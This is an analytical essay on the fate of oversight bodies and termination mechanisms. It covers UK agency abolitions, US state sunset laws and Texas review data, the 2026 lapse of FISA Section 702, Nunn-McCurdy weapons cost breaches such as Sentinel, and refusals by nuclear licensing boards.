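If organizations survive because they have grateful clients, checking bodies should struggle to survive. A weapons program employs people in many congressional districts. The office that tests the weapon employs far fewer, and the people who deal with it most are often those it criticizes. The public benefits from its work, but each person benefits only a little.

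British evidence supports this for bodies that only give advice. *Agency termination in the UK* (2015) analysed the government's 2010 list and found that advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger. An agency's age also made a difference, but a change of governing party since its creation did not. The list records ministers' proposals, which are weaker evidence than actual closures. Advisory bodies are also usually small and cheap to shut, and many of them don't check anybody.

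Among the twelve bodies Dommett and Skelcher studied, those that monitored and reported did worse than those that issued licences. The government abolished the tribunals council and the Audit Commission, which supervised the auditing of local government, but kept the regulators of fertility clinics, human tissue and private security. Closing a licensing body immediately creates a problem for the people who need its licences, while the problem created by closing an auditor may take years to appear. The Museums, Libraries and Archives Council, whose role one interviewee described as "a body of challenge" to museums, had the same weakness, and there was no outcry when the government abolished it.

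The Audit Commission's board learned of the decision to abolish the commission a few hours before the public did. In Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*, an account of the Institute for Government's research, several interviewees called the decision ideological and said that officials worked out the details afterwards. By 2014 the government expected shutting the last parts of the commission to cost more than keeping them, but it shut them anyway "to finish the job". Local authorities have since paid much more for auditors and often struggled to find any.

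American cases are more mixed. *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* (Shockley, 2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the Civil Aeronautics Board (which regulated airlines) and the Office of Technology Assessment all ended. The National Endowment for the Arts, which gives grants to artists and arts organizations, survived. Shockley attributes its survival to a lively network of institutions around it that could produce political support in a crisis.

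The three agencies that Congress closed regulated or advised, while the one that survived gave out money. But the two regulators controlled prices and competition in industries that Congress had decided to deregulate, and had little left to do by the end. Their power to issue licences did not save them once Congress no longer wanted the licences. The sample is also very small, and unless someone measures the strength of an agency's network before the attempt to close it, the network may be judged strong only because the agency survived.

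The Office of Technology Assessment is the clearest of the three cases. Its clients were the congressional committees that requested its reports, and it had a staff of about 140 and a budget of around $22 million. The new Republican majority of 1995 wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending first, and argued that other organizations could supply the same advice. The office had defenders in both parties, including the Republican congressman Amo Houghton, but few voters had heard of it. Congress stopped funding it but never repealed the law that created it. Some of its work resumed seven years later, in 2002, when GAO began doing technology assessments for Congress.

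The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee continued to exist after it stopped reviewing gene therapy experiments. It had reviewed them for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In 1996 the NIH director proposed abolishing the committee. After protests it survived, but it lost its power to approve or reject experiments. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual experiments, renamed it, and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnology in general. A count of organizations might record this as a change of mission rather than the end of the committee's check on gene therapy experiments.

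There was a reasonable case for ending the committee. The Food and Drug Administration also reviewed gene therapy trials and could halt them, and officials argued that a second review of increasingly routine research added delay without making anyone safer. If they were right, the committee ended because its job was done. It still fits the pattern, since the researchers who dealt with it most had little reason to want it back.

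The Pentagon's operational testing office has kept its name and mission but lost most of its capacity. Congress created it in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered large cuts, which he said would save money. They amounted to about 74% of the staff and nearly 80% of the budget, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In August 2026 the office removed its public reports from its website, although the law requires it to publish the annual ones.

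A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That concern is real, but it does not explain the earlier cuts. Together, the two changes leave outsiders with much less information about whether weapons work. Meanwhile, the Pentagon proposed a $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, protested in a letter, whereas the grocery stores had got a clause in the defence bill.

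The split of the Atomic Energy Commission shows that reorganization can also strengthen a check. From 1946 the commission developed nuclear technology, and from 1954 it also promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics said its regulators could not be strict while they answered to people whose job was to get reactors built. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and moved its regulators to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own commissioners and budget. The research and weapons work went to a separate agency.

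Critics of nuclear power wanted stricter regulators, but they were not the only reason a separate licensing agency was created. President Nixon wanted one partly because it might approve reactors faster, and the oil crisis had made energy research urgent. Because utilities needed licences, nobody proposed leaving nuclear plants without a regulator. The separation formally removed a conflict of interest, but habits changed more slowly. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found that some of the old agency's promotional attitude still influenced the new regulator, many of whose staff had come from the old agency.

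## Sunset clauses

A law, agency or program with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it, much as a military base listed for closure closes unless Congress blocks the closure. The date applies even if the program is doing well, whereas a cost limit matters only when a program overspends.

*There Goes the Sun*, an introduction from West Virginia University's Knee Center, distinguishes expiry dates in single statutes from general sunset laws, which schedule reviews of many agencies. Most of the evidence on termination rates comes from general sunset laws in American states, and Texas has kept some of the longest records.

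### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas law gives each agency an expiry date, typically twelve years after its last renewal. Well before that date, the agency reports on its own performance to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, which has twelve members, ten of them legislators. The commission's staff spend three to eight months examining the agency and then publish recommendations. After a public hearing, the commission votes on whether the agency should continue and what should change, and its decisions go into a bill.

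Both chambers and the governor must then approve the bill. If it passes, the agency usually gets another twelve years. If it fails, the agency keeps its full powers for one year while it winds up its work.

An agency with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature passes a bill to renew it, so its opponents only have to block that bill. A few bodies, including river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, are reviewed but don't face this risk. Most courts and universities are exempt from review.

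### From Colorado to 36 states

In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told President Roosevelt that the government should abolish every agency within ten years of creating it. Otherwise, Douglas thought, industries would capture the agencies that regulated them. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" at the suggestion, but Roosevelt did not act on it. McMurtry (2002), in *Federal Sunset Proposals*, credits the modern sunset law to the Colorado branch of Common Cause, a campaign group that had struggled to reform the state's regulators. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982.

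Congress came close to following them. In 1978 the Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill requiring Congress to review nearly all federal programs at least once every ten years. The bill never became law, and interest faded in the 1980s as deficits turned attention to the annual budget.

By 1990, twelve of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. They complained that reviews took too much time and money, drew heavy lobbying, and ended fewer agencies than people had hoped. By 2002, McMurtry could identify only 18 states with a clearly active sunset law. Texas had nearly dropped its own in 1993, when the governor, the lieutenant governor and the speaker of the House all wanted to abolish the sunset commission, but the commission's supporters in the legislature saved it.

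Some states gave up sunset reviews even though they had closed many agencies. Daniels (1994), in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, lists 50 terminations in Illinois, 29 in Connecticut and 28 in Arkansas. Earlier research cited by Daniels found that the states that quit, apart from Illinois, had weak legislatures with part-time members and few staff. Reviewing an agency properly takes a lot of work. In the early 1980s, Texas staff spent about 540 hours on each review.

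### How often a review ends something

The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The state abolished 42 bodies outright. It abolished another 54 but moved or merged their functions, so only the 42 outright abolitions could count as stopping a program.

| Record | Reviews | Bodies ended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas since 1977, abolished outright | 603 | 42 | 7% |
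| Texas since 1977, abolished with functions moved | 603 | 54 | 9% |
| All sunset states, 1976–1989 | – | – | about 13% |
| Eleven states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 104 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |

The 13% figure comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures, as cited in McNeely (1994), *Is the sun setting on the Texas sunset law?*. Baugus and Bose (2015) assembled the eleven-state sample in *Sunset Legislation in the States*. Including Ohio nearly doubles the sample's average, because Ohio reviews many small boards and temporary committees and ended 79 of 274. Alaska, Connecticut, Delaware and Arizona reviewed 48 bodies between them and ended none.

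Even Texas's figures depend on how the commission classifies agencies. In 2001 it reported 44 agencies abolished and 11 consolidated. Its current count of outright abolitions is lower, presumably because it has since reclassified some of the 44 as consolidated.

Most terminations came early. According to Daniels, the states had ended 271 bodies by 1982, after six years, and 325 by January 1989. If the two counts are comparable, they ended only 54 in the next six or seven years. Texas ended 14 of the first 53 bodies it reviewed, or 26%, but several of them were already inactive. A first round of reviews removes the agencies that nobody would miss, which leaves later rounds with agencies that have defenders.

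A 7% chance of abolition every twelve years is about 0.6% a year. Including the bodies whose functions moved raises the yearly rate to about 1.4%. Lewis found a yearly rate of 3.8% for federal agencies, which faced no general sunset law. The comparison is rough, because Texas can also close agencies between reviews, and Lewis followed newly created agencies, some of them meant to be temporary. Still, these figures provide no evidence that a sunset law makes agencies end unusually often.

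### What ended and what carried on

According to McNeely, most of the bodies that Texas and most other states terminated were minor. Many sunset laws apply only to regulators, including the boards that license workers such as barbers and electrologists. When a state closes a licensing board, people in that occupation keep working without the state checking them.

From 1929 a Florida state commission controlled who could enter the trucking business and approved the prices that firms agreed on among themselves. The regulation came up for sunset review in 1980. According to a case study in the files of the Alaska Legislature, the Florida Trucking Association lobbied hard to keep it, since it protected existing firms from competition. The Senate passed a bill to keep a looser form of regulation, while the House voted to free all prices. The House never appointed negotiators to settle the difference,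 and the law lapsed on July 1.

The sunset ended a check on Florida's trucking industry while the industry kept operating, and the state moved safety enforcement to its transport department. Deregulation may well have been good policy. In a survey about nine months later, no more than 10% of respondents thought it had done harm.

Oversight sometimes continues even after a sunset clause abolishes the agency responsible for it. In 2025 the Texas legislature abolished the state's Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill, and transferred the lottery and charity bingo to the licensing department. The Texas dental board also lapsed in the 1990s, after it failed to reach the compromise the legislature wanted with another board. Lawmakers re-created it in 1995.

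Sunset laws have not obviously made government smaller either. Florida terminated 90 agencies in about a decade and created 104 new ones.

### Reform, bargaining and lobbying

If sunset laws rarely end anything important, legislatures must have had other reasons to keep them. Supporters say that the threat of abolition makes agencies improve. By its own estimate, the Texas commission's reviews have saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on the commission. Jonathan Waller, whom Baugus and Bose cite, compared state budgets and found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

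Baugus and Bose see the sunset clause mainly as a bargaining tool. A legislature creates an agency, but the governor runs it, and the agency drifts toward the governor's preferences. The legislature can threaten to cut off the agency's money, but when the agency is a small board inside a large department, a threat to defund the whole department is hard to believe. A sunset date lets legislators threaten the board alone, and only a few boards have to lapse for the others to take the threat seriously.

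This explains why legislators like sunset reviews even where the reviews end almost nothing. It also fits the Texas legislature's record of enacting 80% of recommendations since 2001. But Baugus and Bose reached their conclusion mostly by eliminating alternatives and quoting satisfied legislators. They did not test the theory's prediction that agencies move closer to the legislature's wishes after a review.

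They had expected to find legislators using the threat of abolition to extract donations and favours from the people an agency regulates. The evidence for this was weak in many states, but they tested it only indirectly, by looking at who sat on the review committees. In Texas, Common Cause examined campaign contributions in 1979 and found that legislators adopted the fewest of the commission's recommendations on lawyers and estate agents, the professions that had given the most.

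Lobbyists can also use the renewal bill to advance proposals that would fail alone, because the legislature has to pass the bill to keep the agency. The review of the Texas utility regulator turned into a fight over telephone deregulation. Governor Ann Richards, whose appointees were trying to clean up the state's insurance regulator while it was under review, called the process "the lobbyists' full-employment act". Consumer groups have benefited too. In 1981 a generic drug bill that had repeatedly failed became law as part of the pharmacy board's renewal.

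These accounts are compatible, because a deadline gives bargaining power to whoever can block the renewal, and the result depends on what they ask for. The Texas evidence seems to fit bargaining best, with a good deal of lobbying, and abolition serves mainly as the threat that makes both possible.

### A very large estimate of economic growth

Jones and Quandt's *An iridescent sunset* (2025) estimates the economic effects of sunset laws using about 60 years of state data. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adoption was associated with a 27% rise in real GDP per person within ten years, or about $9,000. The gains tapered off after about five years. The average gain was meaningfully smaller when the researchers excluded states without a good comparison match, and some groups of states showed smaller or negative effects.

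Closing a few dozen minor boards seems unlikely to make a state a quarter richer. An oil boom that faded in the early 1980s would produce much the same pattern of early gains. Alaska, Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana all adopted sunset laws in 1976 or 1977, just before oil prices soared, and oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in 1977. The smaller estimates are easier to believe, but even those may partly reflect which states chose to adopt the laws.

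### Federal clauses that ran out

Congress never passed a general sunset law, but it often puts expiry dates in individual statutes. Two well-known ones ended restrictions.

After Watergate, Congress passed a law in 1978 under which a panel of judges could appoint an independent counsel to investigate senior officials. The law expired unless Congress renewed it every few years, and Congress let it lapse in 1992 before reviving it in 1994. By 1999 Republicans had been through the long Iran-Contra investigation and Democrats had been through Kenneth Starr's investigation of President Clinton. Neither party fought hard for another renewal, and the law expired that June. Investigations already under way could continue. For new ones, the Justice Department wrote rules that let the attorney general appoint special counsels and dismiss them for good cause, which gave the executive branch more control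 over investigations of itself.

The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 prohibited the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Its sponsors accepted a ten-year limit to get it through Congress. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, but then rejected the whole bill. President Bush had said he would sign an extension, but House leaders never brought one to a vote. The ban expired in September, and manufacturers could again sell the guns to the public.

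### The surveillance law that lapsed in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies, without a court order for each target. In 2025 there were about 350,000 targets. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it each time it was due to expire until 2026.

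Critics of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act object that the FBI can search messages collected under it for Americans' communications without a warrant. In April 2026 the House rejected both an 18-month and a five-year extension, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. Congress passed short extensions instead. A three-year compromise seemed possible by early June. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking Trump's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that after the appointment even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law. It lapsed on June 12, for the first time since 2008, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

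The surveillance continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire. A court had approved a year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, they would generally need a separate order for each target, supported by evidence that the target works for a foreign power. Two senior Republican senators have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

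Congress had still not restored the law in early December. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore it before the new Congress began, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close. One option was to add the renewal to the annual defence bill. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing this, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes the question as unsettled in mid-November.

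The dispute illustrates the bargaining that Baugus and Bose describe. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's approval procedures for searches into law. Critics now hope to get a warrant requirement in exchange for their votes. So far, the lapse has changed the terms of the negotiation but has not stopped any surveillance.

### Who gains when nobody acts

McNeely points out that killing a bill is much easier than passing one. Suppose a renewal has to get through a committee, two chambers and a president, with an 80% chance at each step. If the steps are independent, it passes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The other 59% of the time, whatever the sunset clause covers ends.

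This 59% favours stopping the activity if the date is on a program, and restarting it if the date is on a moratorium. A date on a regulator's powers works much like one on a moratorium, because the industry can carry on without the regulator.

Lobbying widens the difference between sunset clauses on programs and those on moratoriums. A program ends by default, so its defenders lobby to keep it, which is probably why most reviewed agencies survive. With a moratorium, the default favors the companies that want to resume, and they are often the best organized group. The public that benefits from the moratorium has to organize and win a new vote each time it is due to expire.

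A moratorium can outlast its expiry date if it has organized supporters. Starting in the early 1980s, Congress used its yearly spending bills to ban new oil and gas leasing in large areas of coastal water. Each ban lasted a year, but coastal states helped get it renewed for about 25 years to protect their fishing and tourism. In 2008 gasoline passed $4 a gallon, and Congress let the ban lapse.

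## Cost limits that are meant to cancel weapons programs

The best-known cost limit on weapons programs is the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982. Since 2009 it has required the US defense secretary to cancel a major weapons program whose costs have risen too far, unless the secretary certifies to Congress that the program should continue. Secretaries have certified nearly all of these programs.

### From overrun to certification

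The law sets limits on growth in cost per unit, measured both with and without development costs. A breach is critical if either figure is at least 25% over the program's current estimate, which the Pentagon may have revised, or 50% over the original. Smaller breaches, called significant, start at 15% over the current estimate or 30% over the original and only have to be reported to Congress.

After a critical breach, the secretary must find out why costs grew, estimate what it would take to finish the program, and price the alternatives. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must then terminate the program or certify five things within 60 days of the due date for a cost report to Congress:

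- The program is essential to national security.
- No alternative would provide acceptable capability for less money.
- The Pentagon's director of cost assessment considers the new estimates reasonable.
- The program is more important than the ones that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers are able to control its costs.

Some summaries list four findings and omit the one about alternatives. PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, which reprints the law as of April 2026, still lists all five.

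A certified program loses its most recent milestone approval, which is the Pentagon's permission to enter a phase such as full development. Officials must restructure the program to address the cause of the overrun. Until they get a new approval, they can sign new contracts only if the restructuring requires them.

### How often a breach ends a program

The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in May 2016, counts 24 critical breaches from 2007 to 2015. It names three programs that the Pentagon cancelled after a critical breach: the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, the VH-71 presidential helicopter, and the ground mobile radios of the Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS). That is a halt rate of 12.5% per breach. The 24 breaches involved fewer than 24 programs, because the Navy's Remote Minehunting System had two.

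According to the *Fact Sheet* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, 37 programs had breaches after 2007 and the law ended only four. But 37 is the number of breaches, not programs, and 13 of them were classed as "significant", which doesn't put a program at risk of termination. One of the four cancellations, the Navy Area Defense missile program, happened in December 2001, before the period in question. These errors nearly offset each other in POGO's cancellation rate of 11%, and POGO is right that breaches rarely end programs.

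The cancellation rate is lower over a longer period. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) counts 39 critical breaches from 1997 to 2009. The Pentagon declined to certify only two of the programs, Navy Area Defense and the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports 12 critical breaches from 2012 to 2021. Seven of them came in 2016 or later, and the report names no program that ended after any of those seven.

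| Period | Critical breaches | Programs named as cancelled | Halt rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2009 | 39 | 2 | 5% |
| 2007–2015 | 24 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 1997–2015, combining both counts | 53 | 4 | 8% |
| 2007–2021 | 31 | 3 | 10% |

These rates are uncertain because the reason a program ended is often unclear. GAO lists five more programs that ended after a breach, including the VH-71 and the Comanche helicopter, but could not tell whether the breach was the reason. Adding the four that are not already in the 1997–2015 row would double its rate to 15%, although some of them may have had significant rather than critical breaches.

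The presumption of termination that Congress added in 2009 is also hard to evaluate. About 6% of critical breaches led to a cancellation before the change and about 10% afterwards, but each period had only two cancellations.

Even after these cancellations, the Pentagon still wanted what the programs were meant to provide. When the Army gave up the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter, its secretary promised to find another way to provide the same "critical capability". By law, the report on a termination must explain how the Pentagon will meet any remaining military need.

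### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that has been in service for about fifty years. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that the program had a critical cost breach. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, put the overrun at that time at 37%. When the Pentagon certified the program that July, it put the overrun at 81%, even after restructuring. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) gives the new cost estimate as at least $141 billion, and an 81% overrun implies that the earlier estimate was about $78 billion.

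The Pentagon also withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development, as the law requires. In February 2026 it expected to decide on a new approval by the end of the year (Losey, 2026, *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*). On December 5 an official said the approval was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). By then Sentinel had gone more than two years without approval.

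Work on the Sentinel ICBM continued anyway, and the program assembled an inert missile upright that September (Stassis 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). The restructuring may even enlarge parts of the project, as the Air Force might buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

Congress did not use the missing approval to slow Sentinel. In July 2025 Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, proposed withholding money until the program regained its approval, but the House Armed Services Committee rejected the proposal 42 to 15. That month the committee's defence bill added $400 million to the president's request for Sentinel, and the Senate's version added $2 billion.

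There is a reasonable case for continuing. Because of the delays, the Air Force may have to operate the Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, and it has to ration parts for test flights. If the United States keeps land-based nuclear missiles, it will eventually need to replace or refurbish them. Critics doubt that the country needs them, or that the Pentagon looked hard enough at cheaper options. During the review, the House committee voted to have GAO check whether it covered a real range of alternatives, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024).

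### Who decides, and when

Termination is the default both for a weapons program that exceeds its cost limit and for a Texas agency that reaches its sunset date, but the weapons program can avoid it much more easily. The agency needs a bill to pass two chambers, while the program needs only a certification from the defense secretary, who runs the department that wants the program and is usually on its side. The official who judges the new cost estimates also works in that department, and an outsider would struggle to disprove a finding that a weapon is essential to national security.

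In June 2010 the Pentagon announced that it had certified six programs together, including the F-35 fighter and the DDG-1000 destroyer (Garamone 2010, *Six Programs Certified for Oversight Under Nunn-McCurdy Law*). Of the 47 programs that GAO found had breached either threshold between 1997 and 2009, 18 did so more than once. The Space Based Infrared System High, a missile-warning satellite program, did so four times.

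POGO calls certification a "box-checking exercise" and wants to require congressional approval for any program to continue after a critical breach, or at least after repeated ones. *H.R. 4372* (2025), a bill from Garamendi and the Florida Republican Carlos Gimenez, would have barred the secretary from certifying a program after a second critical breach. The House committee adopted most of the bill, including faster reporting of overruns, but dropped the ban on certification. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 did not change the secretary's power to certify.

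Breaches also tend to come late, with more than half of those from 2007 to 2015 occurring after production had begun. Once a program manager has good reason to suspect a critical breach, it can take up to 255 days for the secretary to certify the program, or 285 if the cost report has to wait for the president's budget. Some analysts complain that the process often spans two budget cycles, so Congress may fund the program again before it gets the findings.

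A late breach makes cancellation harder to justify, even for an impartial official. Suppose the estimate for a radar has risen from $10 billion to $14 billion, and a rival design would cost $9 billion. Before any work starts, the rival is the better buy. But once the Pentagon has spent $8 billion on the radar, finishing it costs another $6 billion, which is $3 billion less than switching to the rival. The official can then truthfully certify that there is no cheaper alternative, although the radar was a bad choice.

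Earlier warnings might help. The Joint Staff, which advises the military's top commanders, began reviewing some programs when they were 10% over the current estimate or 25% over the original. GAO also tried applying the law's percentages for the original estimate to research and development spending alone, because that money is spent first. Under that test, nine programs that had no breach in 2009 would have had a critical breach.

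### Changing the baseline or the number of units

Before 2006 the law compared costs only with the current estimate, so the Pentagon could avoid a breach by raising the estimate. If costs rose by 20% three times, and officials reset the estimate after each rise, the program would be 73% over its original estimate without ever having been 25% over the current one. Congress fixed this by adding the comparison with the original estimate, which officials can revise only after a critical breach. According to the Pentagon, 11 programs that had been under the old limits had significant breaches under the new ones.

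Managers can also change how many units they plan to buy. A manager on the Marine Corps AH-1Z attack helicopter program reportedly said the program had cut a planned purchase from 105 helicopters to 58 to avoid a critical breach. Buying fewer units usually raises the average cost per unit, because the development cost is spread over fewer of them, but it can lower the average if the cancelled units are the most expensive ones.

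The same arithmetic produces false alarms. The Army cut its order for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 30,000 to 6,264 because it decided it needed fewer. The cost per shell rose by nearly 200%, even though the program's total cost fell by 36%. In response to cases like this, Congress changed the law in 2011 to let a program keep its milestone approval if a change in quantity explained nearly all of the increase in unit cost and was not a reaction to rising costs, delays or technical trouble.

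That exception depends on officials being candid about why the quantity changed. The Pentagon blamed the DDG-1000's breach on a cut from ten ships to three and denied that the program had performed badly. Its own root-cause analysis also cited ten new technologies, four of which were immature when the program started. The Army blamed the Apache helicopter's breach on adding 56 newly built aircraft to a program that had been upgrading old ones. Pentagon cost analysts concluded that the program would have had a critical breach even without them.

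The law does not cover the cost of operating and maintaining a weapon, which analysts put at two thirds or more of its lifetime cost. It also applies only to major programs, so it may not cover those on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route meant to deliver within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 23 expensive middle-tier programs, on which the Pentagon plans to spend at least $49 billion. GAO has found that almost half of the programs on this route started with immature technologies, which makes delays more likely.

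### What the law was written to do

The Nunn-McCurdy Act began as a reporting rule. In the early 1980s the costs of the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile had grown sharply, and Congress wanted to hear about such overruns. McCurdy expected the prospect of a bad reaction from Congress, the White House budget office or the public to make senior Pentagon officials ask whether a program was still worth its new price. But Senator John Tower compared the reports to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

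By that standard, a low halt rate is not necessarily a failure. A 25% overrun shows that somebody estimated or managed badly, but the weapon may still be worth buying. Even a program certified to continue must be restructured and approved again. GAO describes Sentinel's breach as an opportunity to finish designing its launch facilities and fix problems with its software and requirements, but says the results will depend on whether the Air Force takes that opportunity.

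The law might also work by deterring overruns. Breaches of both kinds fell from about 5.7 a year between 1997 and 2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. But the Congressional Research Service noted in 2016 that few analysts credited the law with the improvement. It listed other possible reasons, including tighter budgets, better cost estimates and fewer new programs.

The law works unevenly even as a reporting rule. Congress learns that a program is in trouble, and since 2009 a certification has had to come with an analysis of the causes. The regular cost reports are less consistent. The Congressional Research Service found that the reports from 2012 to 2022 included technical reasons for some programs' breaches, but for others only the fact that costs had grown.

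## Regulators and review boards that can refuse

Regulators and review boards, unlike a defense secretary certifying a weapon, usually judge other people's projects, and many can refuse before work begins. How often they refuse varies widely. American drug officials have blocked about one in eleven new applications to test a drug on people, while federal wildlife officials conducted 88,290 reviews without stopping any project.

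### Licences for nuclear reactors

A company that wants to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States must first convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the plant would be safe and get a licence from it. When residents or campaign groups contest an application, a licensing board of NRC judges hears the dispute.

In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let Commonwealth Edison run the two reactors it was finishing at Byron, Illinois. *Review of ALAB-793* (Fitzgerald, 1985) recounts the case for the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission's inspectors had found no serious construction defects when they visited in 1982, but the contractors could not show that the people checking their work were qualified, so those checkers might have missed something. The company was already having a sample of the checkers' work reinspected. A checker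 passed if the reinspection agreed with at least 95% of their objective findings, such as measurements, and 90% of their judgments about welds. The board refused the licence the month before the final results came in.

An appeal board agreed that Byron could not have a licence while there was real doubt about the checkers, but thought the licensing board should have waited for the results. It ordered a new hearing, and the commissioners voted 5 to 0 not to review that decision (Chilk, 1984, *ALAB-770*). All the sampled checkers at the three firms in question passed on objective findings, but five failed on welds. The plant's engineers found that none of the faults affected safety. In October, nine months after the refusal, the licensing board authorised the licences. The first reactor had approval for full power by February 1985 (NRC, *Facility Operating License No. NPF-37*).

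According to a campaign group's 2012 press release (PR Newswire, *Calvert Cliffs-3 Reactor License Denied*), licensing boards had only ever refused two reactor applications, one for Byron and one for a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. The French company EDF had bought out its American partner in the Calvert Cliffs project in 2010, according to the NRC, and American law bars foreign-owned companies from holding a reactor licence. The developer had already abandoned the reactor by the time the commissioners upheld the refusal (Power Magazine, *NRC Denies UniStar’s Petition for Review of Foreign-Ownership Issue*).

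Neither refusal clearly ended a reactor. According to *Executive Order 14300* (Trump, 2025), companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978. Two refusals equal about 1.5% of that number, and the rate of actual stops is close to zero.

NRC staff can also turn down an application without a hearing. In January 2022 they rejected one from Oklo, a start-up that wanted to build a small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. NRC (2022) said the application still lacked information on several key topics after almost 22 months of requests, audits and meetings, and that Oklo could reapply. The NRC told Oklo the gaps were too large for staff to schedule reviews of key parts of the design.

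Oklo has since made progress through the Department of Energy, which in June 2026 approved a preliminary safety analysis for Aurora, a reactor Oklo plans to build at one of the department's laboratories (World Nuclear News, *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor*, 2026). Like the Atomic Energy Commission before it, the department is both promoting nuclear power and judging a reactor's safety. Under a new NRC rule, the agency's reviewers can build on the department's authorisation of a demonstration reactor when a company later applies for a commercial licence for the same design.

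### The licensing deadlines of 2025

In May 2025, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The order enforces these deadlines by capping the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants.

The deadlines require the NRC to approve or refuse an application, and a reactor still has no licence until the NRC grants one. They could lead to more refusals, because officials who used to keep asking for missing information would have to turn the application down. But the order lets the NRC suspend a deadline when the applicant is at fault, and other parts of it push toward approval. It directs the NRC to cut staff, weigh the economic benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and help quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

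The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded that Trump's nuclear orders had compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the White House now has to approve changes to the agency's regulations. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejected that conclusion in an interview for *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) and said the agency would take longer than 18 months if safety required it.

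The NRC has also shortened its hearings, which often took years. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) describes a schedule of about a year for most disputes. A hearing will now start soon after the agency agrees to hear an objection, while NRC staff are still reviewing the design. Licensing boards may therefore more often face a decision before all the evidence is available, as the Byron board did.

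### Shutting a reactor that already has a licence

In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors shut down because engineers had wrongly added up the forces an earthquake would put on the reactors' pipes. The computer program let forces in opposite directions cancel out. If one part of the calculation gave a force of 10 and another gave −8, the program recorded 2. The NRC wanted engineers to ignore the signs and add the forces, which gives 18, or to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 13.

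A single earthquake could therefore have broken a reactor's cooling system and disabled the emergency system meant to replace it. The engineering firm's defenders suggested milder measures, and NRC (1979) explained why none would be enough. Running at lower power would not reduce the stress on the pipes, nobody could forecast earthquakes accurately enough to watch for one, and extra staff would not strengthen the plant.

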